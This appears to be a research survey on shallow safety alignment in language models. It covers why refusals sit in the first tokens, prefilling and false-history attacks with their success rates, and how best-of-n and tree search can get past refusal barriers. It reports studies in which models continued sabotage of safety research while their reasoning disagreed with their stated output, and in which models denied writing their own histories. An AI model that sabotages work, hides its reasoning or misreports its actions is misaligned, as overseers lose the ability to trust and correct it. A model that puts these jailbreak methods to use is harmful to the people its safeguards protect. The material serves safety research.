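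Later tokens may stay close to the base model even when the base model is not certain of them. Averaged over many examples with similar prefixes, training pushes a token's score by the share of examples that use the token minus the probability that the model gives it. If written refusals continue "I cannot" with "help" half the time and "assist" the other half, and the base model does the same, the pushes cancel. The size of the push therefore depends on how closely the base model's continuations match those in the training data. At the start of DPO, when all pairs carry equal weight, the pushes also cancel for rejected answers that continue as the base model would.

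DPO can also make alignment shallow because it gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A large change in the probabilities of the opening tokens can be enough to rank a pair correctly, and updates then shrink for every token in both answers, including the late ones.

The theorem also covers only training that moves the weights a limited distance, because the step size it allows shrinks as the number of steps grows. It assumes that training succeeds at the opening.

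Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on harmful answers and saw large updates at the first tokens, which supports the link between surprise and update size. But those tokens were surprising because of the earlier safety training, so the experiment does not show that a base model learning to refuse follows the same pattern.

### Does position itself weaken training?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to token position in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, the AAAI 2026 version of their study. They argue that early tokens receive strong gradients because they depend on shorter chains of earlier text, while the signal for later tokens gets diluted. They add that early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many parts of the loss. On their account, safety training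 starts to change the model's preferences throughout an answer but does not complete the change at later positions.

The claim about shorter chains is doubtful for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes every position through the same number of layers, and in training the error at each position reaches the weights directly. Later tokens do have more text to attend to, but this alone doesn't show that their gradients are weaker. Bach and colleagues define a gradient size for each position, but their main evidence is the declining divergence and the counts of tokens the base model still prefers. Both are outcomes of training and would look much the same under the other explanations.

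The recovery examples of Qi and colleagues changed later tokens without any special weighting for position. This suggests that position alone does not weaken the signal, because if it did, ordinary training should also struggle to teach a late refusal.

### Refusal as a state the model cannot leave

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A language model fits this description if a state is all the text in its context window. In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) use this to study how deep safety training should go, calculating the chance that a model ever reaches a harmful state.

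In the simplest case there is just one unfinished state. At each token, the model refuses with probability a, completes the harmful answer with probability b, and otherwise carries on. The chance that it ends in harm is

b / (a + b)

If b is 1%, a base model that breaks off into a refusal 0.01% of the time produces harmful output in 99% of cases, while a safety-trained model that breaks off 2% of the time produces it in 33%.

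In the main theorem of Kao and colleagues, each training update adds a push toward staying in a refusal, and the pushes get smaller over time. In their example, the chance of staying starts at 0.70, rises to 0.77 after one update and 0.84 after two, and ends near 1. By their formula, the refusal becomes permanent after 65 updates. But under the same update rule, the chance reaches 0.9985 after five updates and would pass 1 at the sixth, so Kao and colleagues add a normalization step. The figure of 65 is therefore little guide to when a refusal becomes permanent.

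A more basic problem is that they choose the push toward refusal instead of deriving it from a training objective. The model describes what training would achieve if it worked at a given depth, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training stays shallow, as Young also points out. It also assumes that a language model never leaves a refusal once it has begun one, but an answer starting "I cannot, but ..." is a counterexample.

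Their experiments tested whether the position of refusals in training examples matters. They trained three small models on 100 harmful requests and had Llama 3.2 1B, itself a very small model, judge the answers. Gemma 2B's average safety score was 0.35 before this training. It rose to 0.42 with refusals at the start, 0.46 with refusals at random later positions, and 0.61 when the parts of each example rotated through every position. The gap between 0.42 and 0.46 is smaller than the typical variation between categories of request, so it is weak evidence that placing refusals later improves safety by itself. *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, the version presented at NeurIPS, reports that rotation improved scores across six models.

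### Weights that serve every position

Young's main theorem about where training ends up assumes that each position has its own parameters. But transformers use the same weights at every position, so training aimed at the opening also shifts the probabilities of later tokens. Young analyzes this case in an appendix and calls the late shift incidental. Beyond the harm horizon, that shift is uncorrelated with expected harm.

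That result follows almost from the definition, because expected harm no longer varies beyond the horizon, so nothing can correlate with it. Young also predicts that at late positions a safety-trained model will differ from its base model but will be no more likely than the base model to return to a refusal. This does not follow from the theorem, because weights that make "I cannot" more likely at the start may also make it somewhat more likely later.

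An experiment by Bach and colleagues suggests that some of the effect of safety training extends past the first few tokens, at least a short way. At each token, they amplified the difference between the raw scores of the safety-trained and base models. With four tokens of a harmful answer already supplied, this cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general benchmarks moved by no more than two points. If the difference at those positions had nothing to do with safety, amplifying it should not have helped. But the fifth token is still early in an answer, where the two models differ most.

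Ma and colleagues came close to building an exact harm horizon. In one version of their method, the reward depends only on whether the model's written decision to comply or refuse is correct and whether some reply follows, so the wording of the reply cannot affect the reward. They found that the effect of training was concentrated on the brief assessment and decision before the reply. This fits Young's theory, but the assessment and decision also come first in the output, so an effect that simply declined with position would look much the same.

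### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations agree that ordinary safety training gives later tokens a weak signal, but they imply different remedies.

| Proposed cause | Change that should deepen alignment |
|---|---|
| The model rarely writes harmful openings (Qi and colleagues) | Start some training answers from harmful openings, with the same reward |
| The opening settles the harm score (Young) | Reward a return to refusal at every position |
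| Later tokens are already predictable (Lyu and colleagues) | Train on later tokens that the base model would not expect |
| Gradients weaken with position (Bach and colleagues) | Strengthen training at later positions |

Recovery examples make several of these changes at once. They start the model partway through a harmful answer, train it to refuse from there, and do so through a shift that is unlikely under the base model. Their success therefore cannot show which change caused the improvement. A better test would run RLHF from harmful openings while keeping the reward the same. Later behavior should improve if the main cause is that the model rarely writes such openings, but not if the reward model gives a low score whatever follows them.

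*SAVeR²* (2026) trained reasoning models with rewards that a program can check. On safety data, the trained models diverged strongly from the base model throughout the output, but on general data they diverged very little. A fixed decline in divergence with token position cannot easily explain this. Young's theory can explain it if the outcome stays open until the reasoning reaches a conclusion, and Lyu and colleagues' theory can if safety reasoning looks unlike anything the base model would write. Some of the divergence might also come from a new style of reasoning rather than a greater readiness to refuse.

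*Any-Depth Alignment* suggests a cause that isn't in the table. The paper reports that alignment is concentrated in the assistant header, the special tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, because training uses them so often. Refusal would then depend on the header, which happens to come just before the first token of the response. If so, repeating the header should make a refusal more likely even partway through a harmful answer.

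Young proposes measuring, on the same harmful prefixes, how far the safety-trained model diverges from the base model and how likely each model is to return to a refusal. If the divergence stays above zero at late positions but both models are equally likely to return to a refusal, the late change is incidental, as Young predicts. If the safety-trained model is more likely to do so, then training on the opening has had some protective effect at later positions.

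## What models do when a harmful answer has already begun

Prefilling lets researchers study a model partway through a harmful answer that it would almost never begin by itself. As in the earlier two-token example, the chance that a direct request produces a harmful answer is the chance of a compliant opening multiplied by the chance of harm after it, if we leave aside refusals that later turn harmful. Prefilling measures only the second of these chances. Suppose a model opens compliantly once in 10,000 tries and then continues to a harmful answer 57% of the time. Direct requests will produce a harmful answer about once in 17,500 tries, while a prefilling test of the same model will give an attack success rate of 57%. The higher rate is relevant only if something gets the model past its opening.

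### How quickly refusals disappear

Qi and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in 2024, using the same harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had used to measure divergence. They gave the safety-trained model the first few tokens of each answer and let it write the rest. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate rose from near zero with no tokens supplied to 42.1% with five and 57.0% with 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, where the divergence between the safety-trained and base models was also highest.

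Even with 40 tokens in place, 43% of the answers did not count as harmful. Safety training may still have had some effect at that depth, or the model may have written weak and incomplete answers that fell short of the judge's top score. The success rate alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

*Any-Depth Alignment*, released in October 2025, extended the experiment to much longer openings and newer models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Ordinary models rarely write long harmful answers, so the researchers trained a GPT model to be misaligned and had it respond to requests from four benchmarks, with answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers then gave the tested model up to 2,500 tokens of an answer, let it write 50 more, and searched those 50 for a stock refusal phrase.

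On AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, refusal rates fell from near 100% with no answer supplied to below 10% after the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer. This was also true of gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper treats as a more deeply aligned model, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time on each of the four benchmarks.

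Subtracting these refusal rates from 100% does not give an attack success rate, because a model can stop helping without using a stock phrase, for example by becoming vague, and can also refuse after the 50-token window. If a model had the same chance of breaking off at every token, a 10% refusal rate over 50 tokens would imply a chance of about 0.2% per token, or 88% over 1,000 tokens. A short window could therefore make a model that usually stops eventually look like one that rarely does.

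Gemma-2-9B is unlikely to break off a harmful answer once it is well underway. Its refusal rate on AdvBench after 500 tokens was 0.4%, or about 0.008% per token. At that rate, it would have only an 8% chance of breaking off over the next 1,000 tokens, and by then it could have written most of the harmful content.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model could represent text as harmful without that information much affecting the next token, and *Any-Depth Alignment* provides evidence that this happens.

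The researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier that labels text as harmful or harmless using a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state. They trained it on about 30,000 conversations, two thirds of them harmless. They inserted the assistant header (the tokens that open the model's turn) at every 25th token of each answer, up to the 500th, and recorded the model's internal state there. On new conversations, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless text with more than 99.5% accuracy across the model families tested, compared with the roughly 67% that always guessing "harmless" would have scored.

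The probe did consistently worse when it read the state at the answer's own last token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful and harmless text became easier to separate at the inserted tokens as the answer went on, but harder to separate at the last token. This matters because an ordinary answer contains no inserted tokens, and the model chooses its next word from the state at the last token. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

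For these reasons, the behavioral evidence is more convincing. When Gemma-2-9B continued a harmful answer after 500 tokens, it refused in 0.4% of AdvBench cases. The rate rose to 99.2% when the model was asked to judge whether its previous response was harmful. Reinserting the tokens that open a turn also restored refusals in most of the well-aligned models, which makes it a possible defense. It worked less well on a DeepSeek reasoning model, even though the probe still detected nearly all the harmful text.

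A model may recognize that the text is harmful only because it is asked, so these results don't prove that it recognized the harm while writing. But they do show that the model can recognize the harm, and that this ability rarely leads it to refuse when it is simply continuing the text. Training that only taught models to recognize harmful text better would therefore miss much of the problem.

### Harmful text after a refusal

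A prefilling test begins the answer with harmful text, so the model's position in the answer equals the amount of harmful text already written. Lyu and colleagues varied the two separately by placing a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and letting the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, and a passage of ten tokens could be enough.

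They also compared this with ordinary prefilling on two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that had been trained further, one on more examples of plain refusals and the other on examples in which the model recovers from a harmful opening. The table shows attack success rates.

| Further training | Harmful text supplied | At the start | After part of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 25 tokens | 75.3% | 76.6% |
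| Plain refusals | 100 tokens | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 25 tokens | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 100 tokens | 20.9% | 34.3% |

Having already begun to refuse did not protect the model trained on plain refusals. These rates are higher than the 57.0% that Qi and colleagues found with 40 tokens. However, the two studies used differently trained models and possibly different judges, so comparisons within each study are more reliable.

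Lyu and colleagues base their objection to counting tokens on this result, but it is still compatible with shallow safety alignment. If a model behaves like its base model after the first few tokens, it should continue a harmful passage there just as the base model would, whatever came before. The result counts against the simpler idea that a model becomes safe if training protects its first 10 or 100 tokens. The recovery-trained model shows a milder form of the same weakness, because it had learned to recover from harmful text at the start of an answer and did so less well elsewhere.

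As an alternative to counting tokens, they propose a margin that can be calculated at any point in an answer:

margin = log p(harmful passage | text so far) − log p(refusal | text so far)

If the model gives the harmful passage a probability of 0.01 and the refusal 0.0001, the margin is ln 100, or about 4.6. A negative margin means the refusal is more likely. The margin depends on the passages chosen and their length, so in practice Lyu and colleagues average the log-probabilities over tokens and use the most likely of several short refusals.

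The margin at a given point describes the danger there better than the point's depth does. Depth still helps describe where training has changed a model, but neither measures how likely the model is to reach that point. A model that has begun to refuse will rarely insert a harmful passage on its own, so the high success rates after a refusal apply mainly when someone else supplies the text.

### Unfinished answers and false histories

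Whether users can write the start of a model's answer depends on the provider. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can do this. For a while, Anthropic let customers do it with Claude too, and its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping preambles and keeping Claude in character during role-play.

Anthropic ended prefilling, which let developers write the start of a model's reply, with the Claude 4.6 models in early 2026, and its documents give two reasons. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". The developer documentation instead says that newer models follow instructions well enough for Anthropic to consider most uses of prefilling unnecessary. It lists getting around unnecessary refusals among the old uses, so the feature that helped developers with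 overcautious models could also help people misuse them. Models older than 4.6 still accept prefilled replies.

Developers can still include complete assistant messages earlier in a conversation. Anthropic calls this full-turn prefilling when the messages are false, such as ones that show Claude cooperating with misuse. In partial-turn prefilling, which Anthropic describes as more powerful, the developer supplies an unfinished message for the model to complete. Opus 4.6 remained vulnerable to full-turn prefilling, though slightly less so than Opus 4.5.

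The findings on turn-opening tokens suggest why an unfinished message is more effective than a false history. Models are most likely to refuse at the start of a turn. After a false history, the model still starts a new turn, but after an unfinished message, it continues one that has already begun.

Anthropic kept partial-turn prefilling available to its own automated auditor, a model that holds test conversations with Claude, because prefilling can help draw out Claude's descriptions of itself. Anthropic told the scoring model not to count behavior produced this way toward many of the scores, because it offers no opportunity for real misuse. A good result in this audit is therefore not evidence that Opus 4.6 would stop partway through a harmful answer. Outside researchers can't repeat the tests from *Any-Depth Alignment* on Claude 4.6 and later models through the public interface.

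Anthropic has since restricted other kinds of editing. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the system checks whether anything before a block of the model's reasoning has changed since the model wrote that block. For accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, such a change causes an error by default. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives a different motive for this rule, which is to prevent distillation (training another model on Claude's output). The check applies when a request sends reasoning back to Claude, so it does not seem to rule out a false history that contains no reasoning.

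Testers have also used false histories to study how models behave as agents on tasks with many steps. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute had a separate model begin sabotaging a research task. The institute cut off the record at various points and presented it to each tested model as that model's own earlier work. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The institute found no model that started sabotage on its own.

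When Mythos Preview did continue, and the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning and visible output disagreed in 65% of cases, meaning that it reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless. The share was 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

These rates are far below those in the prefilling experiments, but several differences could explain the gap. The models are newer, sabotaging safety research is a different kind of harm from answering a dangerous question, and the tested models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use when asked. The institute considers the test less direct evidence than watching for spontaneous sabotage, because a model may never encounter such a history in practice. A model could realistically encounter one when it takes over another model's unfinished project.

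### Text the model did not write

In all the results on harmful continuations above, the model being tested was continuing text it had not written.

| Result | Who wrote the text already in place |
|---|---|
| Success rates by prefix length (Qi and colleagues) | A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused |
| Refusal rates down to 2,500 tokens (*Any-Depth Alignment*) | A GPT model trained to be misaligned |
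| Harmful passages after a refusal (Lyu and colleagues) | Supplied from prepared refusals and harmful answers |
| Continued sabotage (UK AI Security Institute) | A separate model |
| Repeated sampling of unaltered requests (Chouldechova and colleagues) | The tested model itself |

A language model has no separate record of who wrote the text it reads, but the text can contain clues. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models treat their own writing differently from other text. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability widely. A 99/1 split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.06 nats, and a 50/50 split has 0.69.

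Five chat models answered the same 20 harmless prompts, and each was then given all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text. However, the gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no gap, so the effect comes from later training.

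Part of the explanation may be that chat models settle on an answer before they start writing it. When asked to pick a food and explain why it is interesting, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct repeatedly chose the same few foods. When the researchers prefilled its answer with a different food, its entropy stayed higher for the rest of the answer. They conclude that a model's behavior after a prefill differs from its natural behavior. They did not test harmful requests, so the effect on refusals is unknown, but a model that is less certain how to continue might also be more likely to break off a harmful answer.

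In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when someone has inserted text into their side of a conversation, and whether they go along with it. To keep refusals out of the results, the researchers used harmless choices where the model had a stable preference, such as between indie games and blockbusters. They inserted text arguing for the opposite choice in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier turn.

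When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged an untouched conversation. Detecting an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. When the inserted text was the start of its answer, Opus 4.5 identified the text as foreign but followed it anyway in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its own preference without identifying the text as foreign. Differences in writing style mostly affected detection, while disagreement with the model's preference mostly affected resistance.

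Opus 4.5 denied producing 88% of the histories it was given that showed an agent behaving in seriously misaligned ways. This figure is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues had no misaligned records from Opus 4.5 itself for comparison. The newer Opus 4.6 denied producing even most of its own successful work on software tasks. Some models were also more likely to claim a success than a failure, and Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags left by the testing software as a reason for denying that it had written a text. When models only had to continue a conversation, they almost never remarked on a replaced turn.

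Whether one model looks safer than another can also depend on where the text came from. In flagged or user-rated conversations from Opus 4.5 and 4.6 themselves, Anthropic found that users had persuaded Opus 4.6 to cross its ethical limits less often than Opus 4.5. Anthropic then took conversations in which two smaller Claude models had behaved badly and had each Opus model rewrite the response. On these, Opus 4.6 was no better than Opus 4.5 at keeping to its limits. The two sets of conversations also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

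The compliant openings a model writes itself also follow a different mix of requests than supplied ones do. Researchers can supply an opening for every request in a benchmark, but a model on its own opens compliantly mostly on requests where its refusals are weak. Suppose a benchmark has 100 requests. On 99 of them, the model opens compliantly 0.1% of the time, and half of those openings lead to a harmful answer. On the last, it opens compliantly 50% of the time, and 95% of those openings lead to a harmful answer. Supplying a compliant opening for every request produces a harmful answer in about 50% of cases. When the model writes the compliant opening itself, the rate is 88%, because most of these openings come from the one weak request.

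The bias can also run the other way. If the model opens compliantly on the last request because it is likely to give a harmless answer, and only 5% of those openings lead to harm, the rate of harm for self-written openings is 12%. Prefilling results could therefore underestimate or overestimate how often harm follows an opening that the model wrote.

Qi and colleagues argue that shallow alignment also explains two attacks in which the model writes the opening itself. In one, the attacker alters the request to make a compliant opening more likely. In the other, the attacker samples many answers under varied settings until one doesn't begin with a refusal. Their success shows that self-written openings can lead to harmful answers, but the success rate combines how often the model opens compliantly with how often it then goes on to give a harmful answer. To separate the two, researchers would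 have to collect compliant openings from the model, sample many continuations of each, and compare them with continuations of supplied openings to the same requests.

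## How step-by-step search changes which answers are reached

Prefilling supplies an opening that the model would rarely write, while search has to find one among the model's own samples. Every method below pairs a language model that suggests text, called the proposer, with a scorer that rates the suggestions. The methods differ mainly in how much text the proposer writes before the scorer makes a choice. This affects which rare answers they can reach.

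### Four methods on one puzzle

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A language model can write this in three steps: 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), Yao, Yu and colleagues tested that year's GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games.

Best-of-n sampling draws n complete solutions independently, scores each one and returns the best. It discards the rest, so if one of them has a good first step but a mistake in the third, the good step is lost too, and the next sample starts from scratch.

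Beam search holds a fixed number of partial solutions, say five. At each step, it extends each of them in several ways, ranks all the extensions together, keeps the best five and permanently drops the rest. In the traditional version, the score is the language model's probability for the text so far. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, point out that a continuation must score well at every depth to survive. Refusals are the most probable text when a safety-trained model receives a harmful request, so this version would mostly keep them, and a search for anything else needs a different scorer.

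Tree of thoughts makes each step a meaningful unit, such as one equation, and uses a language model to score steps as well as propose them. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 list possible next equations, then rate each partial solution three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program kept the five best after every step, much as beam search does. They also describe a depth-first version, which follows the most promising branch until the scorer rates it hopeless, then goes back a step and tries the next branch.

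Monte Carlo tree search repeats four phases, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, set out for language models:

1. Selection follows the existing tree from the start, choosing at each point a step that has scored well or that the search has rarely visited.
2. Expansion samples new next steps from the language model and adds them to the tree.
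3. Simulation continues from there to a complete answer and scores it.
4. Backpropagation uses that score to update the value of every step on the path.

If several solutions that begin with 13 − 9 = 4 reach 24, the value of that step rises and later rounds visit it more often. The search keeps less-visited steps in the tree and may return to them later. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the simulation in some versions with a trained model that estimates the value of an unfinished answer. In one of these versions, the program commits to a step after a number of rounds and can't return to an earlier one.

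GPT-4 solved 4% of the games when it wrote one step-by-step solution for each. When it wrote 100 for each, at least one was correct in 49% of games. Tree of thoughts solved 45% when it kept one partial solution at each step and 74% when it kept five. Some of this gain may come from the different prompts and the extra calls for scoring.

About 60% of the single solutions had failed after the first equation, because 24 could no longer be reached. Only about one in ten of the others ended up correct, and the rest failed at later steps. Keeping a good partial answer should help with this kind of problem.

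### How far best-of-n can move a model

Best-of-n changes the distribution of answers without changing the model. For any one request, the KL divergence between the answers it returns and the proposer's ordinary answers obeys

KL(best-of-n, proposer) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The limit is 3.1 nats for n = 60 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Many papers had treated this formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a coin flip. If the scorer prefers heads, best-of-n returns heads almost every time once n is large. The true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula keeps growing with n.

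The bound holds whatever the scorer rewards. A simpler limit is that best-of-n can multiply the probability of any kind of answer by at most n, since such an answer has to appear among the n samples. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, best-of-60 cannot return a harmful one more than 60% of the time.

Neither limit is a good measure of safety. Suppose the scorer ranks every harmful answer above every harmless one and does not otherwise distinguish between answers. Best-of-60 then raises the harmful share from 1% to 45%, with a divergence of only 1.4 nats. Beirami and colleagues also analyze a method that keeps sampling until an answer passes a threshold. If a share p of answers pass, its divergence is log(1/p), so even a model that gave only the harmful 1% of answers would be just 4.6 nats from the original. They note that an adversarial scorer can turn best-of-n into an effective attack.

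This divergence is between the search's output and the safety-trained model. The curves in earlier sections compared the safety-trained model with its base model, so the two sets of values are not interchangeable.

For search that picks the best of n candidates at every step, Beirami and colleagues multiply the bound by the number of steps. Choosing among 20 candidates at each of three steps gives a limit of 6.1 nats, compared with 3.1 for choosing among 60 complete answers. The simpler limit, on how many times as likely a particular answer can become, rises much more, from 60 for the complete answers to 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20) for the step-by-step search.

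### Hard and soft limits set by the proposer

A scorer can only choose among steps that the proposer has suggested. Suppose a safety-trained model gives one step a probability of 2% and a rival step 98%. If the search samples five candidates, the chance that the 2% step is among them is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

The step is missing in the other 90.4% of cases, so even a perfect scorer cannot select it. With 20 candidates, the chance that the step is among them rises to 33%.

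This is a hard limit if the search never samples again at the same point. In the usual setup of Feng and colleagues, the program samples a set number of next steps, removes duplicates and then fixes the list. For sentence-sized steps, they used between 5 and 20 candidates. They acknowledge that the tree omits steps the model could write, and more rounds of search do not add them. They also describe a setting that allows resampling. With resampling, ten fresh draws of five candidates would find the 2% step 64% of the time.

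Other methods have a stricter cutoff. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts each new step with one of the proposer's N most probable tokens, so a lower-ranked token never starts a step, however long the search runs.

The proposer can also act as a soft limit, which delays a step without excluding it. AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, selects moves that have a high value, a high prior probability and few visits so far. *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025) gives a version for language models, in which the search picks the step with the highest total:

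value + w × prior × √N / (1 + n)

The prior is the probability the language model assigns to the step. N counts visits to the point where the steps branch, n counts visits to this step, and w sets how strongly the search explores.

Suppose both steps are already in the tree with value 0. Since w and √N are the same for both, the search compares 0.02 for the unvisited step with 0.98 / (1 + n) for its rival. The rival's score drops below 0.02 once 1 + n is greater than 49, so the search first tries the 2% step after about 49 visits to the rival.

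From then on, its measured value matters. If it scores 1 while the rival stays at 0, nearly all further visits go to it. If it also scores 0, it gets its second visit when the rival has had about 98, and the ratio stays near 49 to 1. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) cites a general result that visit counts under such rules approximately solve an optimization problem that balances value against a penalty, much like the RLHF objective.

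The wait of 49 visits depends on the rival's value and the search formula. If the rival has a value of 0.5 and w is 1, the wait is about 720 visits. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) starts every unvisited move at −1, the value of a loss, and sets w at about 2.5. With these settings, the wait is just under 500 visits against a rival with value 0. *Scattered Forest Search* (2024), a method for writing code, puts the 1 + n under a square root, which raises the wait to 49², or about 2,400 visits. The paper reports that performance depends heavily on the quality of the prior.

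Other design choices weaken the soft limit. The selection rule in the survey by Wei and colleagues has no prior, and its exploration bonus is infinite for an unvisited step, so every step in the tree gets one visit before any gets a second. AlphaZero adds random noise to its priors to ensure exploration. If noise raised the rare step's prior from 2% to 10% and lowered its rival's to 90%, the wait would fall from 49 visits to about nine.

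A search can limit a rare step twice if it samples candidates according to the model's probabilities and then uses those probabilities again as priors. The step is unlikely to enter the tree, and if it does, it receives visits slowly. Ding and colleagues found that a proposer with very concentrated probabilities can make a search settle too early. They increased the exploration bonus where the proposer was less certain.

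In a model with shallow safety alignment, both limits are strictest at the start of a response, where a refusal has nearly all the probability. Later in the response, the model's probabilities are close to those of its base model. The search can still miss steps there, but mostly the same ones it would miss with the base model as proposer.

### One barrier or several

In this section, a barrier is a point where most samples turn into a refusal. The calculations below are illustrative and assume that samples are independent, that each has the same chance of passing a given barrier, and that the scorer always keeps a sample that passed if there is one.

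Start with a single barrier at the opening, which a sample passes 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of 60 samples gets through is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 45%

Branching at later steps doesn't help the search get past that barrier. If the search spreads its 60 samples evenly over three steps, it samples the opening only 20 times, and its chance of getting past the barrier falls to 18%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 samples of the opening. Cooper and colleagues give the same figure for finding any event with a 1% probability. Real barriers can be much higher. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some requests, harmful answers appear only after 10,000 or more samples.

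Now suppose there are three barriers in a row, and a sample passes each one 10% of the time. A whole answer passes all three 0.1% of the time, so 60 whole answers succeed with probability

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ = 6%

A search that takes 20 samples at each step gets past any one barrier with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. It gets past all three with probability

0.88³ = 68%

Step-by-step search has an advantage because it can pass the barriers one at a time. It keeps an opening that worked and uses its next 20 samples only on the second barrier.

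| Chance of passing each barrier | 60 whole answers | 20 samples at each of three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% at the opening, none later | 45% | 18% |
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 6% | 68% |
| 1%, 30%, 33% | 6% | 18% |

The last row has almost the same overall pass rate as the second, but most of its difficulty is at the opening. Twenty samples nearly always get past the later barriers, so the result depends almost entirely on the opening.

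These comparisons favor sampling whole answers, because 60 complete answers contain 180 steps while the step-by-step search generates only 60. With 180 steps, the step-by-step search could take 60 samples at each of the three 10% barriers and succeed 99.5% of the time. In the one-barrier case, a program that stopped each refusal early could use 178 of the 180 steps on openings and succeed 83% of the time. That gain comes from stopping early and requires no branching after the opening.

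*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same contrast in general form by comparing a target distribution with the proposer's. Here the target would be the proposer's distribution restricted to answers that pass every barrier. The computation needed to sample whole answers grows with the largest ratio of target to proposer probability for any complete answer. The computation needed to sample step by step grows with the largest such ratio at any single step, multiplied by the number of steps. With three 10% barriers, these ratios are 1,000 and 10, so a success takes 1,000 whole answers on average but only 30 steps. With one 1% barrier, both ratios are 100, and branching later has no advantage.

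Searching step by step can take far fewer model calls than sampling whole answers, especially when answers are long. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a proposer guesses each of D binary digits at random and only one string is correct. Sampling whole strings until one is correct takes D × 2ᴰ calls to the proposer on average, while using a perfect check after each digit takes 2D. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

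Statisticians have long used this idea, called splitting, to estimate the probability of rare events. Lagnoux and Lezaud (2016), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, describe how it divides a rare event into a series of more likely ones and copies the simulations that get through each stage. It is most efficient when every stage has the same chance of success. Walter (2014), in *Moving Particles*, shows that splitting can reduce the average number of samples needed to reach an event of probability p from 1/p to about log(1/p), which for p = 0.001 means from 1,000 to about 7. This requires a score that can rise in small stages, which a single choice between refusing and complying does not provide.

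Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply splitting to partial answers and weight them to correct for the extra copies, so the result estimates how often the model fails in ordinary use. A search for the highest-scoring answer doesn't make this correction, so its success rate does not show how often users would see the same behavior.

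### Unequal requests and imperfect scorers

The Game of 24 results show that an average pass rate can be misleading. If GPT-4 had a 4% chance of solving each game per attempt, 100 attempts would include a correct solution 98% of the time. The actual figure was 49%, so GPT-4's chance must have been close to zero on many games and well above 4% on others. Requests to a safety-trained model could differ in the same way. If samples pass the opening 2% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half, the average is still 1%, but 60 samples succeed on only 35% of requests, compared with 45% if every request had the same 1% rate.

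The chance of passing a later barrier can also depend on which partial answer the search kept. Suppose half of the openings that pass the first barrier lead to a second barrier with a 20% pass rate, and the other half lead to a dead end. A search that keeps only one opening gets past the second barrier about 49% of the time with 20 samples, even though the average pass rate is still 10%. Keeping several openings reduces the risk of being left with only dead ends, which is one reason to use a beam or a tree.

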